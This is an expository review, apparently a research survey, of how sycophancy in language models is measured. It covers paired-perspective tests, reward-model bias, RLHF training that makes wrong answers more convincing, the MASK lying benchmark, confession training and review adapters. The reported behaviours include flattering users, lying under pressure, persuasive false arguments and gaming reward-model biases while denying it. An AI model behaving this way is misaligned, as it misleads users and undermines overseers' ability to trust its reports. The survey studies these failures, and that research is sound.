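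A model can differ from people without being at fault. To test the scorers, Pulipaka and colleagues had a model write 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. One reply in each pair reached the conclusion that the facts supported, and the other simply endorsed the user. The validation scorer flagged 100% of the first kind and 96% of the second, so it was measuring warmth. The framing scorer did much better, flagging 10% and 88%. Human raters also seem to connect warmth with sycophancy. In the studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* by Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), 877 people read and rated conversations with chatbots, and they consistently rated the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic too.

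*ELEPHANT* has another measure that avoids this problem. It uses 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of which the forum decided in the poster's favor. It pairs each post with a version told from the other party's side. A model shows *moral sycophancy* if it tells both parties that they did nothing wrong. The models did so in 48% of pairs on average, ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B.

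The proposed test could use the same pairs, and nobody would need to know which verdict is correct. The answer the model judges best would be the verdict it reaches when it reads both accounts together and doesn't know which party is asking. If it blames the husband then but reassures him when he asks alone, it has moved from its own verdict towards the one he would presumably welcome.

Changing who seems to be asking isn't enough to obtain that verdict. When *ELEPHANT* rewrote the posts in the third person, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of pairs, down from 40%, and Llama 70B's rate stayed close to 67%. This may be because each account leaves out what counts against its narrator. Some of the 48% may therefore be honest judgement from one-sided evidence, so the model needs to see both accounts.

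### When any rewording moves the answer

Small changes in wording can reverse the apparent result of a sycophancy test. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat. Models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time and to "Luna is the better choice, right?" 41% of the time. By this measure, models look slightly resistant to a user seeking agreement, especially newer models. But ending the sentence with "maybe?" raised agreement to 68%. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. A developer who tested only the "right?" version could conclude that a model was no longer sycophantic.

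The neutral question matters just as much:

| Neutral question | Yes to the neutral question | Change with "right?" | Models agreeing significantly less / more with "right?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | −7 points | 35 / 8 |
| The same, with both names listed first | 31% | −1 point | 14 / 12 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | −17 points | 81 / 0 |

F₀ is also a neutral baseline, so the same thing could happen to F − F₀. A tester would have to check that the result holds across several phrasings of the control.

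Gupta and colleagues found a related fault in SycEval, which had reported that objections cause more sycophancy when made before the model answers than after. At the two mildest strengths of objection, only the earlier objections named a specific answer. When Gupta and colleagues named one in both conditions, the later objections caused more sycophancy in three of their five comparisons.

A bias towards the option that comes last can also look like sycophancy. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) asked models to settle a factual bet between two of the user's friends, and Gemini and Mistral leaned towards whichever friend came second. When the bet was between the user and a friend, models sided with the user more often when the user's claim came last.

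### Agreement that isn't sycophancy

A model that agrees with a user may hold the same view. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) checked for this by having users take opposite sides of 25 topics. Llama-3-8B agreed 90% of the time with users who said books are better than movies, but it usually disagreed with users who preferred movies, which suggests a consistent view rather than sycophancy. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides. The prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual chat, so some of this agreement may be ordinary small talk.

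Buchan then steered the model's activations away from agreement. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%, but agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 14%. A test with only false statements would not have shown the second drop, because the model almost never agreed with those even before steering.

A model may also change its answer because it was unsure to begin with. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, put each question to a model 50 or 100 times before any pressure. If p(a) is the share of samples that gave answer a, the model's uncertainty is the entropy

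H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

which is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when they split evenly between two answers. They then suggested a randomly chosen wrong option. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when H was 0 and 21.9% of the time when it was higher.

Guo and colleagues count only switches at H = 0 as pure sycophancy. This seems too strict, since a model that is 70% sure can also give in to please someone. Still, a switch is stronger evidence of sycophancy when the model clearly favoured one answer. Even a model whose sampled answers all agree may not be certain. Huang and Zhang calculate that 21 identical answers are compatible with up to a 13% chance that the model would answer differently next time.

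### Stubbornness that scores as honesty

A model that ignored everything users told it would get a perfect score on a test that counts changed answers as sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues ran 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence, and applied SYCON Bench's scoring to GPT-5.6-Luna's replies. The scoring recorded a flip in 25 conversations, but their own judge found nothing wrong in 14 of them. The judge also found failures in 9 conversations without a flip, where the model had accommodated the user without changing its position.

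With arithmetic questions, a tester can check whether a changed answer is an improvement. In Huang and Zhang's experiments, when a user confidently asserted the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, and it often redid the calculation first. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones, and it usually showed no new working. A single flip rate counts all these changes together, so it can't distinguish correcting a mistake from giving in to the user.

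Reducing sycophancy can also make a model cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7%, but failures such as ignoring or distorting what the user had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that also asked for warmth avoided that increase and still reduced sycophancy failures to 25%, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules. Anthropic describes a milder form of this trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging or moralizing. Less sycophantic models also tend to update less on good evidence.

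### How many flags would be right

These faults matter more when sycophancy is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are sycophantic, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 40 sycophantic answers and, on average, 47.5 of the other 950, so only about 46% of its flags are right. Catching every sycophantic answer would raise this share only to 51%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would raise it to 81%.

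The rerun of SycEval gave a result similar to this example. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge cleared 20 of the 40 changes that the better grader had flagged. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and found that 9 were valid corrections. In the other 11, the model had kept a correct answer and the grader had misjudged it.

A tester who knows a detector's error rates can still correct the measured share of sycophantic answers. If q is the share of answers flagged, s the share of sycophantic answers caught and f the false-positive rate, the true share is (q − f) / (s − f). In the example, this gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the true share. If Anthropic's classifier had the same invented error rates, the 9% it found in conversations about personal guidance would correspond to a true rate of about 5%, and the 38% for spirituality to about 44%. But the tester wouldn't know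 which flagged answers are sycophantic.

### What a changed answer leaves open

Even a test that recorded every change in a model's answer would not show why it changed. A model that switches from "Canberra" to "Sydney" may have accepted the user's claim, may still judge Canberra correct but expect the user to prefer "Sydney", or may only be repeating a word that has just appeared.

Guo and colleagues measure how sure the model is before it is put under pressure, but not which answer it judges best afterwards. Huang and Zhang compare fifteen tests, including their own, by features such as the wording of the pushback, the model's uncertainty and the use of a control. They don't compare whether the tests ask the model to predict which answer people will approve.

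## Do people approve of wrong answers, and can a model predict when?

The proposed test depends on questions where the answer a model expects people to approve differs from the one it judges best. If people reliably preferred correct answers, such questions would be rare, and a model trained on ratings would gain little by telling people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues investigated both sycophancy and whether human ratings might cause it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023).

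"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in four ways. The user challenged their answers, suggested wrong answers, asked for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, or asked for an analysis of a famous poem while naming the wrong poet. The assistants were more positive about a text when the user claimed to like it. They often repeated the wrong poet's name, although they could name the real poet when asked. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

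### What raters and a reward model preferred

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data, in which raters had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. In the reward formula given earlier, going from 50% to 56% takes a reward lead of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points. Training applies this small effect over many comparisons.

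The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions. In each case, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The possible replies are a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that agrees convincingly. To get the sycophantic reply, the researchers had a model write 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This is limited evidence that the model rewards falsehood itself, because the correction gave no reasons and the sycophantic reply was the best of thousands. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

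Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They couldn't use the internet, and they weren't the people who held the misconception. The experiment therefore measures how well a false argument persuades a bystander, which may differ from how a believer reacts to being corrected.

"Hardest" here means the misconceptions that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true. Approval of wrong answers was more common on questions where a model was less confident in the right answer. It may therefore be hard to find factual questions for the proposed test where the answer a model expects people to approve clearly differs from the answer it judges best.

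Choosing replies by approval can still make them more truthful. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, then used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 replies. This reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth chose them.

### Training on approval

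The researchers in that experiment had asked for sycophantic replies. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval would make wrong answers more convincing without anyone asking for it.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model reads a long passage, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In the second, from APPS, it writes a program to solve a problem. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For APPS, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

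People then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each QuALITY question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program. They earned more when they judged correctly. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
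|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false-positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 on APPS. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

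They also tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe. The method had worked almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993, on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. On the model trained with RLHF, even an improved version of the probe did little better than chance. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent's flaws were deliberate, while the other model had picked up a persuasive style without detecting which of its outputs were wrong. The proposed test would also miss such a model, because the model would give the same wrong output when asked for its best answer.

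Researchers disagree about how far ordinary training would produce these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of the effect to bugs. On QuALITY, the reward model never received the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. The model being trained received a passage cut so short that 86–88% of questions couldn't be answered from it.

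Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. When they supplied the full passage and switched to a newer Llama model, among other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell disappeared. The pattern was also absent when they used the cut passages with the newer model, although accuracy then stayed near chance, so the cuts may not explain the whole original result. The researchers didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain on APPS, where they found milder cuts. Wen told them that the reward model wasn't given the full passage because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either.

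The critique doesn't undermine the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training. But on QuALITY, this looks like the result of training that rewards persuasion when the model usually can't find out the truth. Such a model would presumably give both answers a credence near 0.5, so the proposed test would find only near-ties.

Sycophancy also has sources other than training on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* compares 13 versions of open models, from before and after they were trained as assistants. Before assistant training, every model gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The models rarely dropped an answer merely because the user objected until they had assistant training, after which every version did so. Raters' preference for agreement therefore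 seems to explain giving in to "Are you sure?" better than it explains adopting a user's stated opinion.

### When the question is about the user

Bystanders mostly approve of wrong answers because they can't tell the answers are wrong, but users who ask about their own behaviour may have a different reason. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided with either the forum or them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

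In all three experiments, participants who received sycophantic replies rated them as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper covering two of the experiments, reported quality ratings 9% higher in both and a stated likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. Participants described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one, so they don't seem to have knowingly chosen flattery over accuracy.

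The imagined disputes are better evidence than the live chats that people approve of wrong answers, because the two kinds of reply had matching styles and the forum's verdict gave a rough standard of correctness. In the live chats, the non-sycophantic model was told to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done, so some participants may have rated it lower for being unfair.

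A similar doubt applies to the gap Naveed and Fain found between accuracy and approval. On five-point scales, people rated the persona told to put accuracy first 0.78 points lower on respect than the model without special instructions, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust. But the instructions changed both the persona's tone and how readily it agreed, and the study can't separate their effects. People who discussed policy with this persona also lost confidence in their opinion more often, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6%, which may lead to lower ratings even when the loss of confidence is justified.

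### Reward models that prefer the user's mistake

Reward models affect training more directly than users do. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the best open ones. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no view, then had the user suggest an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases.

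The reward model can pick out the right answer, yet it scores the user's wrong one higher. This resembles the pattern that the proposed test is meant to detect in chatbots. A chatbot trained on those scores could also learn to favor the user's wrong answer over one it can tell is right, even if no human rater would have rewarded that particular answer.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. When the correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, the models' accuracy in preferring it to a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. The researchers reduced this bias by removing the direction in the activations that corresponded to hedging. The same method failed for sycophancy, because they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem.

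### What models assume users want

A chatbot can deliberately seek approval only if it has some idea of what people will approve of. For their work on Verbalized Assumptions, Cheng and colleagues asked models to guess what a user wants. In the open-ended version, the model gives the three descriptions of the user it considers most likely, with a probability for each. For a Reddit poster who had ignored reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave 0.5 to frustration with exclusivity, 0.3 to a search for justification and 0.2 to rebellion against norms.

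"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the guesses about personal questions. On the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of Gemini's. In conversations more typical of everyday use, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

The structured version produces the 0-to-1 scores described earlier, on nine dimensions. One user thought, but wasn't sure, that Laura Bush had owned a spaniel called Millie. Llama 70B scored this user 1.0 for seeking information and 0.2 for seeking validation. If that is typical of trivia, a model may expect little approval for telling a user that Sydney is Australia's capital. Divergent items should then be easier to find among personal questions, where the best answer is harder to establish.

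Cheng and colleagues used these scores to train the probes described earlier. To check the probes, they added a sentence telling the model to assume that the user was, or wasn't, seeking emotional support, and did the same for the other dimensions. All but two of the 63 probes responded in the expected direction.

Moderate steering to weaken the models' assumption that the user wanted emotional support or validation made replies less validating, with little loss of quality. A separate reward model's score for the replies fell by at most about 10%, whereas steering directly against sycophancy could cut it by more than half. Unexpectedly, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies more evasive, so a direction's label doesn't reliably predict its effect.

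The gap described earlier between what people want from a person and from an AI also appeared in a sample of the Reddit posts. People judged that the asker mainly wanted reassurance or emotional support 68% of the time if the question went to another person, and 54% if it went to an AI. With their scores made comparable to people's judgments, the models again assumed that askers wanted this support more often than people did for questions to an AI.

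These participants said what they would expect from an AI, but participants in the advice experiments gave higher marks to replies that took their side. A model could be wrong about what people say they want and still be right about how they will rate a reply, so these results don't establish that the models overestimate how much users approve of validation. A tester should therefore ask the model to predict a specific reaction, such as a thumbs-up or a score out of seven, rather than what the user is looking for.

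### How well models forecast ratings

No forecast of approval can be perfect, because people disagree with each other. When Wen and colleagues compared evaluators' judgements of the same programs, the correlation between people was 0.63. A crude rule about what people check, whether the program passed the two simplest tests, predicted their judgements almost as well, with a correlation of 0.59. Actual correctness correlated with their judgements at only 0.49.

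Language models' own ratings often track people's less closely. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), correlations between predicted and human ratings of model-written dialogue on several qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.44 for Mistral 7B and from −0.25 to 0.31 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people chose the more empathic of two conversations. Each extra point of difference between a model's scores for the two multiplied the odds that people agreed with its choice by 1.15. One point would therefore raise a 50% chance of agreement to about 53%.

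*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that scores from language models and reward models track human ratings significantly less well when the replies are of similar quality. Models can also underestimate how much rewording changes people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), rewording a scenario moved human ratings by 2.20 points on average, but GPT-4's by 0.42 and Llama 3.1's by 1.18.

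Many of these models are old by now, and newer ones may do better. The studies also don't quite measure the ability the test depends on, which is predicting how a particular person would react to a particular answer. A model that scores a reply for empathy may be giving its own assessment, and it could do that poorly but still predict people's reactions well.

### When the forecast is wrong

The test still works when the model wrongly predicts what people will approve of. Suppose the user who suggested Sydney actually wants to be corrected, and would approve of "Canberra" with probability 0.85 and of "Sydney" with probability 0.30 (invented numbers). The model still expects 0.55 for "Canberra" and 0.80 for "Sydney". If it answers "Sydney", it will probably displease the user, but it has still chosen the answer it expected the user to like over the one it judged correct. A tester who selected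 questions by real human ratings would have discarded this one, because the user prefers the correct answer.

Random error does more harm because it can put two answers in the wrong order. Suppose a model's forecasts for two answers differ by 0.10 on average, and each forecast has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a single pair of forecasts ranks the answers wrongly about 24% of the time. If the tester averages nine forecasts for each answer, the rate of wrong rankings falls to about 2%.

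A forecast also adds little if the model always predicts that users will approve of whatever they have just said. The answer with the highest predicted approval is then always the user's own, so the test differs from an ordinary stated-opinion test only in checking the model's credence. A tester could learn more by including users who hold a wrong view but clearly want the truth, such as someone who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital and is checking the answers for a quiz. A model that expects this user to prefer "Canberra" but still answers "Sydney" is probably deferring to the user's claim rather than seeking approval. Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader can test the cause more directly.

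### Whose approval to ask about

Each choice of rater suits a different purpose.

| Rater | What tends to win approval | What the forecast can help to test |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Taking the user's side, at least on personal matters | Whether the model panders to the person it is talking to |
| A paid rater | Correct answers, but also persuasive wrong ones that are hard to check | Whether the model gives answers that its training data would have favoured |
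| An expert with enough time | Mostly correct answers | Whether the model expects accuracy to win when the rater can check |
| A reward model | The user's suggestion and confident wording, as well as correctness | Whether the model has learned what its training actually rewarded |

The same rater can also want different things in different conversations. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic by adding a request for truthful replies to the start of the conversation. A forecast for "a typical user" would not capture this difference, so the tester should describe both the rater and the request.

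The answer a model expects people to prefer can differ from the one it expects a reward model to score higher. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. Its best answer is a hedged "Canberra", and it correctly expects most people to prefer that to a confident "Sydney", but its reward model may have scored the confident answer higher during training. If the model now says "Sydney", a test based on human approval would not flag it, because the model's best answer is also the one it expects people to prefer. A developer with access to the reward model could catch the difference by scoring both answers directly.

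## Can a model be asked for its own best answer?

The simplest way to find out which answer a model judges best is to ask it in a fresh conversation, where no user has expressed a view. Researchers call this belief elicitation. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used it to measure how often models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

### How MASK tells a lie from an error

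MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). For each one, a person wrote a pressure prompt, which puts the model in a situation, such as drafting a press statement, where saying something false would serve some purpose. In separate conversations, the tester asks the model neutral questions about the same proposition.

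According to the benchmark's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *MASK*, the neutral questioning starts with one direct question asked three times, for instance whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the answers agree, the tester asks two related questions once each. The model counts as having a belief only if all five answers are consistent. In the Sydney example, the tester could ask three times whether Sydney is Australia's capital, then ask where the country's parliament sits and where foreign embassies are. For propositions about a number, the tester asks only the direct question, three times.

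Another language model reads each reply and records the tested model's claim about the proposition. A program then counts a lie if the claim made under pressure, S, differs from the belief, B, and an error if B differs from the truth, T.

Lying usually also requires an intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which the output could plausibly deceive someone, but didn't check each reply for intent.

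Among ten leading models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63.0%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples when given one attempt at each, and when given ten, it lied at least once on 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more (the correlation with honesty was −0.60).

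Some newer models score far higher. The leaderboard uses 500 private examples and reports the share in which the model doesn't lie. A September 2025 copy of Scale AI's *MASK* lists Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning at 95.3% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 49.1%, and the top score has since reached 96.3%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 95.4% for that model and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows a developer's instruction to state something it knows is untrue.

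Small differences between the top-ranked models may not mean much. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. Errors at that rate would hardly change the conclusion about a model that lies in half of cases, but they could account for much of a 5% lying rate.

### When the model has no clear belief

The score also rises when a model has no clear belief or replies evasively, because MASK counts neither as a lie. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed an alternative score that divides the number of honest replies by the number of honest replies plus lies. The last two columns of this table compare it with the official score.

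| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Official score | Alternative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gets the best official score of the three although it rarely gives a truthful answer under pressure. The alternative score corrects this but doesn't show how often a model evades. A tester would do better to report all three shares.

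The consistency check lets some guesses through. A model that answered yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin would give the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. If it also guessed on the two related questions, it would pass all five about 6% of the time. The check can also reject an answer the model really does lean toward. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and the other 30% passes the three repetitions only 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³).

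Weak beliefs deserve this attention because models seem to abandon them most easily. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six older models about 3,000 questions with correct answers, then asked again with a suggestion from the user or from "a Stanford professor". The suggested answer was always wrong and different from the model's first answer. Without written reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet adopted the user's suggestion 8% of the time when its first answer had been right and 25% of the time when its first answer had been wrong.

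The same pattern held in 23 of 24 comparisons, which varied the model, the source of the suggestion and whether the model answered with reasoning. The exception was GPT-3.5 with reasoning, which followed the professor more often when its own answer had been right (44%) than when it had been wrong (36%). Every suggestion was wrong, so models that followed one weren't correcting a mistake. Feng and colleagues infer that models are easier to sway when they lack confidence. They didn't measure confidence directly, but Guo and colleagues did, and their results are consistent with this inference.

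A tester should therefore sort the questions by how strongly the model believes its answer before looking at what it tells the user. Questions to which the model gives conflicting answers when asked neutrally belong in a separate category, since it has no best answer to abandon. Questions on which its belief is weak but consistent can stay in the test if the tester reports results separately for small and large gaps in credence between the model's top answer and the next one.

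### What MASK shares with the proposed test

MASK compares an answer given under pressure with one obtained in a separate conversation, as the proposed test does. But it never asks the model how likely people are to approve of either answer, so it can't show whether a lie was also the answer the model expected people to approve of.

In many examples, the pressure comes from instructions rather than from a user's opinion. Depending on the category, 15–25% of the prompts directly ask the model to take a false position, except in the disinformation category, where about half do. In another category, which makes up 27% of the leaderboard's examples, the developer's instructions privately give the model some facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story. A model that lies here may simply be following instructions.

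A tester could add forecasts of approval to MASK, but would often need one for the person who requests a statement and another for the people who read it. Someone who orders a misleading press statement may be pleased with it, while a reader who wanted the facts would not be.

MASK leaves out prompts that present new evidence for the false claim, because these could change what the model believes. A sycophancy test can't leave out the user's opinion, even though it could have the same effect.

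To find out why some models lie more, Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes, including honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that placed more value on the honest outcomes lied less on MASK. This suggests that lying partly reflects how a model weighs honesty against other goals, which may or may not include approval.

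### Models that give in can still pick the right answer

A simpler check tests only whether a model that accepted a user's false claim can recognise the truth elsewhere. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, used this check while studying how to predict sycophancy from activations. They expanded SYCON Bench's false-claim setting to 6,914 conversations. In one conversation, the user asks why swimming right after eating causes dangerous stomach cramps, then defends this myth over four more turns.

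Outside these conversations, the researchers showed each model the false claim and its correction in random order and asked which was true.

| Behaviour in the conversation | Qwen2.5-14B chose the correction | Qwen3.5-35B chose the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in on the first turn | 95.6% | 97.1% |
| Held firm on the first turn | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Gave in at some point | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| Never gave in | 99.1% | 99.4% |

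With two options, a model that guesses at random is right half the time, so each wrong choice suggests roughly one lucky guess as well. On that assumption, Qwen2.5-14B had the knowledge to answer correctly in about 91% of the cases where it gave in at once, and Qwen3.5-35B in about 94%. Ignorance therefore explains only a small share of these cases.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that giving in was genuine sycophancy, which goes further than their check supports. On the first turn, before the user has pushed back, a model that explains why swimming after a meal is dangerous may have accepted the question's premise without examining it. The multiple-choice question shows it the correction, which is easier to recognise than to think of. The check also doesn't show which answer the model judged best when it gave in, because a user's claim can change the model's judgement as well as its answer.

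In a stricter version, the tester would ask the model whether swimming after eating causes dangerous cramps, once in a fresh conversation and once privately after the user has spoken. The tester would not offer a correction either time. If the model has just told the user yes but answers no both times, it has withheld an answer it could still give.

### Asking for a confession

A tester can also ask the model about its answer afterwards. Ren and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o by following its replies with a question designed to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of the role it had been playing. GPT-4o's reports of whether it had lied matched MASK's classifications 83.6% of the time, excluding evasive replies.

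In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to make such reports. After its main answer, the model receives a request for a confession. It then lists the instructions and goals that its answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer.

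A model that cheats can therefore keep its reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the lengths wrong, then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

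On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 11% of those.

Most of the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This limits what confessions can reveal about sycophancy, since a model that a user has convinced that Sydney is the capital of Australia doesn't know it has a mistake to confess. A general request for a confession may also fail to cover sycophancy, because a list of instructions might not include "give the answer you judge most likely to be correct", so the tester should ask about that directly.

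OpenAI also tested an easily fooled judge by using a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse while appearing to improve, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. That seems plausible for cheating on a visible task, but it is less clear for a subtle bias, because "I gave my honest view" is also an easy story to tell.

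### A second persona that reviews the answer

The confession method trains the same weights that produce the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an adapter for honest review. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model answers the user. The tester then switches the adapter on and adds a short instruction to review the answer. The review ends with a pass or a fail.

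To create training examples, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote tasks with two sets of instructions. One set was neutral and the other encouraged a fault, such as praising a user's essay to avoid upsetting them. Claude received the replies to both, along with the instructions that had produced each one, so its reviews could draw on information that an outsider with only the reply wouldn't have. Dietz and colleagues wanted this because the new persona might otherwise learn to imitate an outside reviewer.

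They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. Half the replies showed one of these biases.

| Reviewer | Biased replies caught | Clean replies passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the replies | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
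| The same model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The written reviews are especially relevant to the proposed test. In one, the persona explained that a reply mentioned the populations of countries because the reward model favoured such details. It identified both a fault in the answer and the approval the fault was meant to win, and the other methods here don't obtain both. But the biases were artificial and specific, and a general habit of agreeing with people may be harder for a model to describe.

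The 96% is also somewhat inflated, because Dietz and colleagues tried two to four review instructions for each version and reported the best result. In a separate experiment, they estimated how much the persona relied on knowledge of its own reasoning. They paired biased replies with neutral instructions, or the reverse. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points when Gemma reviewed its own replies, and by 4.5 points when a Gemma model trained on Qwen's replies reviewed Qwen's. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge, although the two sets of replies may also differ in other ways.

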